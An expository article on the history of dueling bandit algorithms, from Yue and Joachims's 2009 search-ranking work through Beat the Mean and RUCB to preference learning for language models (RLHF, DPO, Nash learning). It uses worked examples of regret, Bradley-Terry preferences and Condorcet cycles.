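# From Dueling Bandits to Nash Learning from Human Feedback

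## Choosing by comparison: the problem and its vocabulary

A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options from a set and learns only which one won, not a score for either. It must use these results to work out which option in the set is best. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the problem in 2009, and a research field has since grown around it.

Comparisons are a natural form of feedback when people are the judges. A patient may know which of two treatments was easier to bear without being able to rate either. According to *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (Sui, Zoghi and colleagues), a main motive for the field is that subjective human feedback is typically more reliable as a preference than as an absolute rating. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) adds the examples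 of crowdsourced judgments and the ranking of Xbox players from their online matches.

Developers of language models collect the same kind of data. People read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and most training methods then convert these choices into a numerical score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the win probabilities directly. Its equilibrium is mathematically the same as the von Neumann winner, a randomized choice defined in the dueling bandit literature in 2015.

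### Rewards and regret

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that the word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines and decides which one to play with each coin. Each machine is called an *arm*. In the standard version, arm a pays a random reward with a fixed mean μ(a), which the gambler does not know.

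Take three arms that pay one coin with probability 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Someone who knew these numbers would play the first arm every time and expect 60 coins from 100 pulls. A learner without that knowledge might pull the first arm 70 times, the second 20 times and the third 10 times, for an expected 42 + 10 + 3 = 55 coins. The shortfall of 5 coins is its *regret*. Over T rounds, with a(t) for the arm pulled in round t and μ* for the highest mean, the formula is

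R(T) = Σ [μ* − μ(a(t))], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try inferior arms to find out that they are inferior (exploration), and each such pull earns less on average than the best arm would. Pulling the three arms in rotation forever loses about 0.13 coins a round, so regret grows in proportion to T. A good algorithm shifts its pulls towards the arm that has done best so far (exploitation) at a pace that makes regret grow much more slowly, for instance like log T, so that the average loss per round tends to zero. Most theorems about bandits are upper bounds on R(T) in terms of T and the number of arms, K.

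### Duels instead of rewards

Now suppose the arms pay no coins. In each round the learner chooses two arms, a and b, and sees only which one wins the *duel*. The *win probability* p(a beats b) is the probability that a wins a duel against b. The standard model assumes that this probability stays the same over time and that the outcomes of earlier duels don't affect those of later ones. One of the two arms must win, so p(b beats a) = 1 − p(a beats b). An arm can also duel itself, in which case its win probability is 1/2. The *preference matrix* is the table of win probabilities for all pairs, which the learner doesn't know at the start.

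The *margin* of a over b is 2p(a beats b) − 1. It is −1 when a always loses, 0 when the two arms are evenly matched, and +1 when a always wins. Swapping the arms changes its sign. Many dueling bandit papers use p − 1/2 instead, which is half the margin, so factors of two differ between sources.

Sui and colleagues illustrate the setting with six arms, A to F. The best arm, A, beats B, C, D, E and F with probabilities 0.53, 0.54, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. Suppose the learner duels B against E. The result gives information about B and E, but the regret depends on how each compares with A, which was not in the duel. Sui and colleagues define the regret as the average of A's margins over the two chosen arms, where a margin is A's probability of winning minus its probability of losing. Here the regret is (0.06 + 0.20)/2 = 0.13, a number the learner never observes. (Busa-Fekete and colleagues use half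 this value, which does not change the rate at which regret grows.) Only a duel of A against itself has zero regret, and its outcome gives the learner no information.

Small margins also make learning slow. An expected win rate of 0.61, as between A and F, is two standard errors from an even match after about 80 duels. A rate of 0.53, as between A and B, takes about 1,100 duels to reach the same separation.

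The example assumed that A is the best arm. With rewards, the best arm is the one with the highest mean. Win probabilities do not define the best arm as easily, and *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that the field has several competing definitions. The most common one comes from voting theory. A *Condorcet winner* is an arm that wins against each other arm with probability above 1/2. There can be at most one, because two such arms would have to beat each other, and there may be none.

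### Hidden scores

One way to keep a clear notion of "best" is to suppose that numerical values still exist and that the learner merely cannot see them. Preferences are *utility-based* if every arm a has a hidden score u(a), its utility, and the win probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

p(a beats b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

The function σ is the *link function*. It increases from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 1/2 and σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so that equal scores give an even match and the chances of the two sides add up to one. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), yields the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has an equivalent form that is easier to calculate with:

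p(a beats b) = e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))).

Some dueling bandit papers instead use the linear link (1 + u(a) − u(b))/2, with utilities between 0 and 1, so the margin is the difference in utility.

For a conversion from scores to win probabilities, take an example from Munos and colleagues and give three arms the scores log 9, log 2 and 0, or roughly 2.20, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are 9, 2 and 1. The first arm therefore beats the second with probability 9/(9 + 2), and the whole matrix follows in the same way:

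| Row beats column | A (score log 9) | B (score log 2) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 9/11 ≈ 0.82 | 9/10 |
| B | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the table, because comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about reward models for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

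Assuming a utility is convenient because it heavily constrains the matrix of win probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B with odds of 9 to 2 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1. With 100 arms, 99 score differences determine all 4,950 win probabilities, so a learner can draw conclusions about pairs it has never compared.

However, no utility can produce a cycle, whichever link function one chooses. If A beats B, then σ(u(A) − u(B)) is above 1/2, which requires u(A) > u(B). If B also beats C, then u(B) > u(C). Therefore u(A) > u(C), so A beats C and C cannot beat A. Such preferences are *transitive*, meaning that a beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c.

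Utilities also cannot represent some transitive preferences. If u(A) > u(B) > u(C), then A's score exceeds C's by more than B's does, so A must beat C more often than B does. More generally, utility-based preferences satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: when a beats b and b beats c, a's margin over c is at least as large as the larger of the other two margins. Sui and colleagues alter their six-arm matrix to break this rule. A beats B with probability 0.53 and B beats C with probability 0.53, but A beats C with probability only 0.52. Although the arms still have an unambiguous order with A at the top, no set of scores reproduces the matrix.

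### Condorcet's cycle

Cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. Nicolas de Condorcet described the case in his 1785 *Essay* on majority decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Suppose three users rank three responses. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. In a duel, we pick one of these users at random and ask which of two responses they prefer.

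| User's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Result | A wins with probability 2/3 | B wins with probability 2/3 | C wins with probability 2/3 |

The majority preference is intransitive even though each user's preferences are transitive. Every response loses to some other response by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner.

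Munos and colleagues show that the same cycle can arise even when each person has explicit scores for the responses. The person with the ranking A, B, C gives A, B and C the scores 9, 8 and 7, the person with the ranking B, C, A gives them 4, 6 and 5, and the remaining person gives them 2, 1 and 3. Each person's scores describe that person's preferences correctly, but no single set of scores describes the preferences of the three together. Each response has an average score of 5. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally many duels of each pair also gives the three responses the same score, by symmetry, so it predicts an even match for every pair and does not capture the two-thirds majorities.

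The majorities need not be that large. Sui and colleagues take their original six-arm matrix and change only A's chance of beating C, lowering it from 0.54 to 0.48. Now A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the matrix no longer has a Condorcet winner. A cycle among weaker arms would not have removed the Condorcet winner, because an arm that beats all the others keeps that title regardless of how the others compare with each other. Researchers have defined other winners for matrices without a Condorcet winner, including the Copeland winner (the arm that beats the most others), the Borda winner (the arm with the best chance against a random opponent) and the von Neumann winner.

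### Language models and the word "reward-free"

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and traditionally a designer has to write the reward function by hand. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) gets the objective from people instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two independent 2011 papers on learning from preferences.

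*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known method for language models, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model rated higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

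The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by a single numerical output, and developers commonly fit it to the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. During the last step, as Liu and colleagues set out, the quantity to maximize is

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference policy).

Here the *policy* is the language model in training, the *reference policy* is typically the model after it has learned to imitate the written answers, and the *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The constant τ sets the strength of this penalty, which discourages the policy from shifting toward responses that exploit errors in the reward model. In bandit terms, each possible response to a prompt is an arm and the reward is its utility. A reward model therefore ranks all responses to a prompt in a single order, so it cannot represent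 the three users above.

Several methods do without such a reward, but "reward-free" has two meanings in this literature. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) use the term for methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward network. Their leading example is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. However, DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that it learns a reward implicitly, inside the language model. DPO therefore still relies on a utility and cannot represent cyclic preferences.

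In the stricter sense, a reward-free method does not assume that any utility exists. It accepts whatever win probabilities people's choices produce, transitive or not, and these are called *general preferences*. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) formalizes them as an oracle, a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a win probability, with no further assumption about where the number comes from. Such a method may well need a second network. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two responses side by side, so their pipeline has as many parts as ordinary RLHF. Their method is still reward-free in the strict sense because, unlike DPO, it does not assume a utility.

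The history from dueling bandits to Nash learning from human feedback follows the strict sense, although at its start, in 2009, Yue and Joachims still assumed a utility for every arm and used the logistic link.

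## 2009: search engines and the first dueling bandit algorithms

The first dueling bandit papers came from work on search engines. A search engine operator usually has several ways to rank the results of a query and wants to use the one that serves users best. Paid judges can grade the results, but their grades are expensive and don't reflect who the user is or what they were looking for. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) proposed learning instead from users' clicks, which are cheap and plentiful but hard to interpret.

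### What clicks reveal

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell students who were using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked on the first far more. To check whether the first result was simply better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants and asked judges to rate what the participants had seen. On 36 of the swapped pages, the judges considered the second result more relevant. Students clicked only the first result on 10 of these pages and only the second on 7. The sample is small, but it suggests that students tended to trust whichever result came first.

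Clicks also depended on the rest of the page. The researchers showed another group Google's list in reverse, so the best results tended to be at the bottom. On average, these students clicked on less relevant results than those who saw the normal or swapped list. A click therefore does not measure a result's quality on a fixed scale.

A click also gives information about the results the user skipped. People read the list roughly from top to bottom, so someone who clicks the third result and skips the second has probably seen both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences about 81% of the time. Two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so the clicks were not much worse than explicit answers. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change this accuracy.

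*Interleaving* extends the idea from single results to whole rankings. The search engine merges two rankings into one list, shows the list to a user, and checks which ranking supplied the results the user clicked. Yue and Joachims relied on a 2008 study by Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims for evidence that this works. Several merging rules exist. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that resembles two captains picking teams. Suppose the first ranking is P, Q, R, S, T and the second is Q, R, P, U, V.

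1. A coin flip determines which ranking goes first. Say it is the first.
2. The first ranking contributes P and the second contributes Q.
3. The next unused result is R in both rankings, so R joins the list without belonging to either team.
4. The first ranking contributes S. The second would contribute P, but P is already in the list, so it contributes U.

The user sees P, Q, R, S, U. A click on P or S counts as a vote for the first ranking, a click on Q or U counts for the second, and a click on R counts for neither. The coin flip gives each ranking the same chance of getting the higher position, so users' habit of trusting the top result favors neither ranking on average.

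The more common alternative is an A/B test, which shows the two rankings to separate groups of users and compares, for example, how many people in each group make a purchase. At Airbnb, interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test to reach similar statistical power. But interleaving compares only two rankings at a time, so an operator with many rankings has to decide which pairs to test. This is a dueling bandit problem, with each ranking as an arm and each interleaved list as a duel.

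### Strong and weak regret

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, also 2009) studies the case of a finite number of arms. Its example is a search system for a company's internal documents. The vendor ships the system with K ranking functions, and after installation it has to learn from employees' clicks which one works best. Every duel affects someone who is trying to find a document, so the system should stop showing bad rankings as early as possible. The paper therefore measures regret, not just the number of duels needed to find the best arm.

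Write ε(x, y) for p(x beats y) − 1/2, which is half the margin of x over y, and a* for the best arm. When the learner duels x against y, the two kinds of regret are

strong regret = ε(a*, x) + ε(a*, y)

weak regret = the smaller of ε(a*, x) and ε(a*, y),

and the regret of an algorithm is the sum over all T rounds. Take three arms with a as the best, p(a beats b) = 0.6 and p(a beats c) = 0.8. Then ε(a, b) = 0.1 and ε(a, c) = 0.3, and the possible duels cost the following:

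| Duel | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| a against a | 0 | 0 |
| a against b | 0.1 | 0 |
| a against c | 0.3 | 0 |
| b against b | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b against c | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| c against c | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Strong regret is the average of the two margins, as in the six-arm example of the previous section. Weak regret depends only on the better of the two arms, which suits situations where a user can take the better of two offers and ignore the other. A learner that includes arm a in every duel has no weak regret, whatever the opponent. To avoid strong regret, it must eventually stop comparing a with other arms and duel a against itself.

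### Two assumptions about the win probabilities

The table does not involve p(b beats c), but an algorithm that duels b against c needs some connection between that probability and the other two. Yue and colleagues assume that the arms have a total order, from best to worst, in which the higher of two arms always wins with probability above 1/2. They add two conditions, which apply to any three arms x, y and z in descending order:

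strong stochastic transitivity: ε(x, z) ≥ max{ε(x, y), ε(y, z)}

stochastic triangle inequality: ε(x, z) ≤ ε(x, y) + ε(y, z).

The first condition, from the previous section, sets a minimum for the lead of x over z, while the triangle inequality sets a maximum. In the example, strong stochastic transitivity requires p(b beats c) to be at most 0.8, and the triangle inequality requires it to be at least 0.7. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions and would put this probability at 0.73. A similar model with normally distributed scores also satisfies both. The proofs also work with a looser triangle inequality, in which the right-hand side is multiplied by a constant.

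### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues called their algorithm *Interleaved Filter*. The name refers to its alternating between opponents, not to the merging of search results. The algorithm first looks for the best arm and then plays only that arm.

1. Pick an arm at random as the *candidate*.
2. Duel the candidate against each remaining arm in turn, and keep a separate record for each opponent.
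3. After t duels with an opponent, put a confidence interval of ±√(log(1/δ)/t) around the candidate's observed win rate, with δ = 1/(TK²).
4. If the whole interval is above 1/2, eliminate the opponent.
5. If the whole interval is below 1/2, eliminate the candidate. The opponent becomes the new candidate, and all records start again from zero.
6. When only the candidate is left, duel it against itself for the rest of the T rounds.

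The intervals are wide enough that the probability of any wrong elimination during the run is below 1/T. A wrong final choice leads to regret at most proportional to T, so mistakes add only a constant to the expected regret.

Suppose that T is one million and that the algorithm starts with a, the best of the three arms. It needs about 180 duels to eliminate c and about 1,600 to eliminate b. Each duel with c adds 0.3 to the regret, for a total of about 53. Each duel with b adds only 0.1, but the total is about 160 because there are so many more of them. In general, a match against an arm with a deficit of ε takes on the order of log T/ε² duels and adds ε to the regret per duel. Its total regret is therefore on the order of log T/ε, which is higher for arms that are closer to the best.

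The regret is harder to bound when the candidate is some arm b other than the best arm, a. The algorithm alternates between opponents, so b also plays a, which replaces it as the candidate after roughly log T/ε(a, b)² duels. All of b's other matches end at the same time. By strong stochastic transitivity, a's lead over any other candidate is at least as large as its lead over the second-best arm, so that smallest lead limits the length of every round, which is enough to bound the weak regret.

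The strong regret also depends on the opponent c, which might be far worse than b. A duel between b and c adds ε(a, b) + ε(a, c) to the regret, and the proof uses the triangle inequality to bound ε(a, c) by ε(a, b) + ε(b, c). If b's lead over c is small, the duel adds at most 3ε(a, b). If the lead is large, each duel adds more regret, but b eliminates c quickly. In both cases, the regret of one match is at most on the order of log T/ε, where ε from here on is the best arm's lead over the second-best.

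What remains is to count the matches. Each new candidate is better than the last, and strong stochastic transitivity ensures that the top arms are at least as likely as the others to take over. In the worst case, all the arms above the current candidate have an equal chance. A calculation with this random walk gives about log K rounds, which for 100 arms means about six candidates and not 99. With up to K matches per round, the regret of Interleaved Filter 1 is

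O(K log K log T / ε).

Interleaved Filter 2 removes the factor log K by adding a step called *pruning*. Whenever a challenger replaces the candidate, the algorithm also discards every arm that has lost more duels than it has won against the outgoing candidate, even if the confidence interval still includes 1/2. The evidence against each of these arms is weak, but discarding one is a mistake only if it is better than the challenger. By strong stochastic transitivity, such an arm would be at least as likely as the challenger to beat the outgoing candidate. Yue and colleagues show that the probability of such an arm losing most of its duels while the challenger wins decisively over the same number of duels is at most δ.

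An arm that is worse than the candidate has at least an even chance of a losing record at the end of a round. On average, it therefore plays at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 matches against better candidates. The best arms play more matches, but there are few of them, and the expected total is proportional to K. This gives an expected regret of

O(K log T / ε)

for both strong and weak regret. The dependence on K is better than one might expect, since the number of pairs grows like K². The algorithm never measures most of the preference matrix.

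An algorithm meant only to minimize the number of duels would be designed differently. Yue and colleagues discuss a knockout tournament from 1994 that finds the best element of a set by noisy comparisons. Two poor arms might both lose to the best arm almost every time, while one beats the other with probability 0.51. With the confidence intervals above, a tournament that had to decide between them first would need about 160,000 duels, each adding nearly 1 to the regret. Interleaved Filter avoids this because, if one of the poor arms is the candidate, the best arm replaces it after about 65 duels, which ends the match between the two poor arms.

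### Why no algorithm can do much better

Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on K log T/ε by more than a constant factor. Their proof starts with a matrix in which arm 1 is the best and the better arm of every pair wins with probability 1/2 + ε. They make a second matrix by moving another arm, j, to the top of the order and leaving everything else unchanged. Duels without j have the same odds in both matrices, so the learner can only tell them apart by playing j.

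An algorithm with low regret on both matrices has to play j almost all the time if the second matrix is the true one, and rarely if the first is. To distinguish the two cases reliably enough, it needs information that grows like log T, measured by the KL divergence between the distributions of play histories under the two matrices. Each duel with j provides at most an amount proportional to ε², so the algorithm has to play j on the order of log T/ε² times even when arm 1 is the best. Each of these duels adds at least ε to the regret. The same holds for all K − 1 inferior arms, so the total regret is at least on the order of K log T/ε.

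The logarithmic regret bound depends on the win probabilities staying fixed. Dueling bandits are a special case of *partial monitoring*, a class of problems in which the learner does not see its own losses. Yue and colleagues cite a general result for this class that bounds regret by a multiple of T^(2/3) when an adversary controls the environment. When T is a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while log T is about 14.

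### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

Yue and Joachims treat the case where there is no short list of ready-made rankings to compare. Many ranking functions score each document by a weighted sum of its features, and any change in the weights gives a slightly different ranking. Each arm is then a vector of weights w in d-dimensional space, so there are infinitely many arms.

They assume utility-based preferences, with a hidden value v(w) for each point and p(w beats w′) = σ(v(w) − v(w′)). They also assume that v is smooth and strictly concave, so it has a single peak, w*, and an algorithm can't get stuck at a lesser one. Regret is the strong regret from above, with w* as the best arm.

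Ordinary gradient ascent would compute the direction in which v rises most steeply and take a step that way. Here the learner cannot observe v at all. *Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent* proceeds by trial instead. In each round it

1. draws a random direction u of length 1,
2. duels the current point w against the nearby point w′ = w + δu,
3. moves to w + γu if w′ wins, and stays at w if w′ loses.

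If a step leads outside the permitted region, the algorithm moves the point back to the nearest one inside. The exploration distance δ determines how different the two rankings in a duel are, and γ determines how far a win moves the current point. (This δ has nothing to do with the error probability in Interleaved Filter.)

A single duel can easily send the algorithm in the wrong direction, but on average it moves uphill. In one dimension, suppose a point slightly to the right of w beats it with probability 0.55 and a point slightly to the left beats it with probability 0.45. The algorithm tries each side half the time, so it moves right in 27.5% of rounds and left in 22.5%. Its average movement per round is 0.05γ to the right, which is uphill.

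The same calculation works in d dimensions. Let g be the gradient, at the current point, of a challenger's probability of winning. For small δ, the challenger w′ wins with probability of about 1/2 + δ(g · u). Let X be 1 if w′ wins and 0 if it loses, so that the step is γXu. Averaged over the outcome and over all directions,

E[Xu] ≈ E[u]/2 + δ E[(g · u)u] = 0 + (δ/d) g.

The first term disappears because u and −u are equally likely. The second simplifies because a random unit vector has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each axis. This leaves the gradient multiplied by a known constant, so one bit of feedback per round gives an estimate of the gradient. The paper's exact statement uses a smoothed win probability, averaged over a ball of radius δ around each point. The method builds on 2005 work by Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, who estimated gradients from a single numerical measurement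 per round.

The choice of δ is a compromise. If it is very small, the two rankings are nearly identical and the outcome is almost a coin flip. If it is large, the gradient estimate blurs the shape of v, and users see worse rankings during exploration. In the proof, the first problem adds a term proportional to √T/δ and the second a term proportional to δT. They balance when δ is proportional to T^(−1/4), and both are then proportional to T^(3/4). The full bound is

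expected regret ≤ 2λ T^(3/4) √(26RdL),

where R is the radius of the space, L limits how quickly win probabilities change from one point to the next, and λ approaches 1 as T grows. Average regret per round falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many duels. This is much slower than the logarithmic rate of Interleaved Filter, but there is no minimum gap between arms to rely on, since some points are arbitrarily close to w*.

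Yue and Joachims first tested the algorithm on five artificial value functions in 50 dimensions, with the logistic link. A randomly chosen point had an average regret of about 1. With the best setting of δ for each function, the algorithm's average regret was between 0.30 and 0.76, so on some functions it was still far from the optimum for much of the run. They also compared it with two versions of the 2005 method, which they gave the exact win probability in every round, while they gave their own algorithm only the winner. The two methods performed similarly, and on three of the five functions the dueling algorithm did better than one of the two versions.

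The second experiment used data from Microsoft with 1,000 training queries, about 50 documents per query, and 367 features for each pair of query and document. Yue and Joachims simulated the users with NDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality that equals 1 when the top ten places contain the most relevant documents in the best order. The probability that a simulated user preferred one ranking to another was the logistic function of ten times the difference in their NDCG@10 scores. A difference of 0.02 produced a preference of 55% to 45%.

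After ten million comparisons, the learned rankings scored between 0.589 and 0.596. A ranking support vector machine, a standard method that learned from relevance labels for individual documents, scored 0.612. The smallest gap, 0.016, corresponds to a win rate of 54% for the standard method. The algorithm performed almost the same when it updated after every 100 queries instead of after every query, which is useful because an operator may want to change its ranking only once a day. A large search engine can collect ten million comparisons, but a single company's internal search probably cannot.

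The algorithm worked even though the setup violated several of the theorem's conditions. For instance, the quality measure jumps when two documents change places, and it has more than one local peak. However, the simulation could not test whether a hidden value exists, because the simulated users were built to have one.

### The order behind the comparisons

Both papers replace numerical feedback with comparisons but still assume that the arms have a true order. Yue and Joachims assume it explicitly through the function v. Yue and colleagues need no utility in their proofs, but they require a total order and two conditions that the common utility models satisfy.

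In both papers, a win probability stands for the share of users who prefer one ranking to another. Among the three users of the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If Interleaved Filter 2 starts with A as the candidate, it will almost certainly replace A with C and remove B by elimination or pruning. It then plays C for the rest of the run, although two-thirds of users prefer B to C. If it starts with B, it ends with A, and if it starts with C, it ends with B, so the result depends entirely on the random first pick. Yue and Joachims listed "heterogenous user behavior" among the things that later formulations should cover.

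*Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared ten ranking systems for Amazon's product search by interleaving all 45 pairs, and found no statistically significant cycle of this kind. This supports the assumption of an order, at least for large differences. The test had little chance of detecting a cycle among close competitors, though, because five of the ten systems were statistically indistinguishable from one another. Bi and colleagues did not use a dueling bandit algorithm. They considered the many rounds of such algorithms hard to run at scale, since the operator has to redistribute traffic after each round without letting earlier rounds bias later ones.

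Theorists began to weaken these assumptions soon after 2009. In the taxonomy of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, Beat the Mean (2011) still requires a total order but relaxes strong stochastic transitivity, and several later algorithms require only that a Condorcet winner exists.

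## 2011–2015: finding the option that beats every other

Interleaved Filter requires strong stochastic transitivity, and real search data soon violated it. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reprints a preference matrix that Yue and Joachims had estimated for six ranking functions of the search engine at arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. The best function beat the second with probability 0.55, and the second beat the fourth with probability 0.55, but the best beat the fourth with probability only 0.54.

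Between 2011 and 2015, researchers gave up one condition after another, until they assumed only that a Condorcet winner exists. The following matrix has one:

| Row beats column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A beats both other arms, but B wins more often on average (0.65 against 0.60) because it beats C by a wide margin. A learner that counted wins against random opponents would choose B, the Borda winner.

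### Beat the Mean

Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, kept the total order but allowed the sizes of the leads to be less regular. Write ε(x, y) again for p(x beats y) − 1/2. If arm 1 is the best and j ranks above k, *relaxed stochastic transitivity* requires

γ ε(1, k) ≥ max{ε(1, j), ε(j, k)}

for some number γ ≥ 1. Strong stochastic transitivity is the case γ = 1. The six search functions need γ = 1.25, and the matrix above needs γ = 4, since B leads C by 0.4 and A leads C by only 0.1.

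The algorithm, *Beat the Mean*, repeatedly takes the arm with the fewest duels so far and duels it against a random remaining arm, instead of having one candidate duel all the others. It records each arm's average win rate against these random opponents. When one arm's average is clearly too low, the algorithm removes that arm and deletes all duels against it from the other arms' records. In the example, it removes C first because C's average is far below the others. Deleting the duels against C leaves only those between A and B, and A wins 60% of them. Otherwise, B would still look better than A because of its wins over C.

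The best arm will not be eliminated as long as the averages are accurate. It wins more than half of its duels against any mixture of other arms, and the mean of all remaining arms' averages is 1/2, so some other arm must have the lowest average. But that arm's average can be close to 1/2 and hard to tell from the rest. How hard depends on γ, which the user has to supply in advance. The regret bound is proportional to γ⁷ K log T/ε, where ε is the best arm's smallest lead.

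Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, calculated γ for sets of 16, 32 and 64 ranking functions and got 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3. Even for the smallest set, γ⁷ is about 63,000, so the bound is nearly uninformative. They also warn that setting γ too low can lead the algorithm to the Borda winner, while setting it too high makes the algorithm explore far longer than necessary.

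### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Researchers next dropped the assumption that the arms have a total order. Among random subsets of the 64 ranking functions, cycles became common as the subsets grew, but they rarely involved the top arm, so a Condorcet winner usually remained. Tanguy Urvoy and colleagues had already proposed Condorcet SAVAGE in 2013, an algorithm that assumes only that such a winner exists. It duels random pairs and drops an arm once another has clearly beaten it. Its regret bound grows like K² log T because it may have to duel every pair.

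*Relative Upper Confidence Bound* (RUCB) reaches K log T under the same assumption. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) published its final version under the same title as the 2013 preprint. The algorithm adapts a standard method for ordinary bandits, *UCB*, which plays the arm whose reward could plausibly be the highest. For every pair, RUCB computes an optimistic estimate of the first arm's chance of winning. If a and b have met N times by round t, it is

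u(a, b) = (a's wins over b)/N + √(α ln t / N),

with α above 1/2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so u can exceed 1. For two arms that have never met, u is 2, and u(a, a) is always 1/2. Each round then has three steps:

1. Put every arm that might still beat all the others, meaning u(a, b) ≥ 1/2 for all b, into a pool. Draw a *champion* c from the pool.
2. Choose as *challenger* the arm d with the highest u(d, c), the one that could plausibly do best against the champion.
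3. Duel c against d and update their record.

The first step uses optimistic estimates of the champion's chances of winning, and the second does the same for its opponents. An arm can duel itself only if no other arm has a plausible chance of beating it.

Take α = 0.51, the value in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments, and suppose 499 duels on the matrix above have produced these records:

| Pair | Duels | Wins | Estimates in round 500 |
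|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 240 | 144 to 96 | u(A, B) = 0.715, u(B, A) = 0.515 |
| A and C | 234 | 140 to 94 | u(A, C) = 0.715, u(C, A) = 0.518 |
| B and C | 25 | 22 to 3 | u(B, C) = 1.236, u(C, B) = 0.476 |

In round 500, C is out of the pool because even its optimistic chance of beating B is below 1/2. Suppose the draw makes A the champion from the remaining two, A and B. A then duels C, because C's optimistic chance of beating A, u(C, A), is 0.518, slightly higher than B's 0.515. A wins, and u(C, A) falls to 0.516.

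*Round 501.* The draw picks B this time. The strongest challenger is A, at 0.715. A wins again, and u(B, A) falls to 0.513.

*Round 502.* The pool still contains A and B. If A is the champion, it meets C again.

If B and C keep winning 40% of their duels with A, both estimates drop below 1/2 after about 330 duels each, around round 700. A is then alone in the pool and has no plausible challenger, so it duels itself at zero regret. Exploration continues because the bonus contains ln t, which makes it rise slowly for any pair that isn't dueling, until B or C again looks capable of beating A and gets another duel. By round one million, A will have dueled each of them about 700 times.

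The proof that this works in general starts from the point at which the confidence intervals are reliable for all pairs. From then on, A's optimistic estimates exceed its true win probabilities, which are above 1/2, so A always stays in the pool. Now suppose RUCB picks another arm i as champion and j as challenger. Arm i must have an optimistic chance of at least 1/2 against j. Arm j must look at least as dangerous to i as A does, so i's pessimistic chance against j is at most 1/2 − ε(A, i). The interval for this pair is therefore at least ε(A, i) wide. Its width is 2√(α ln t/N), which means that

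N ≤ 4α ln t / ε(A, i)².

Every pair other than A against itself thus duels only a logarithmic number of times. Summing over all pairs gives K² log T, the bound in the 2013 preprint. The 2014 version improves this bound with a small change to the draw. Whenever the pool shrinks to a single arm, RUCB records that arm as its favorite, and while the favorite stays in a larger pool, it becomes champion with probability 1/2. Once A is the favorite, RUCB stops dueling A against itself only when some challenger might still beat A, and only duels with A can rule that out. Because A is champion at least half the time, on average at most one duel between other arms precedes each of A's duels. The total is then proportional to the number of duels A has with its K − 1 opponents.

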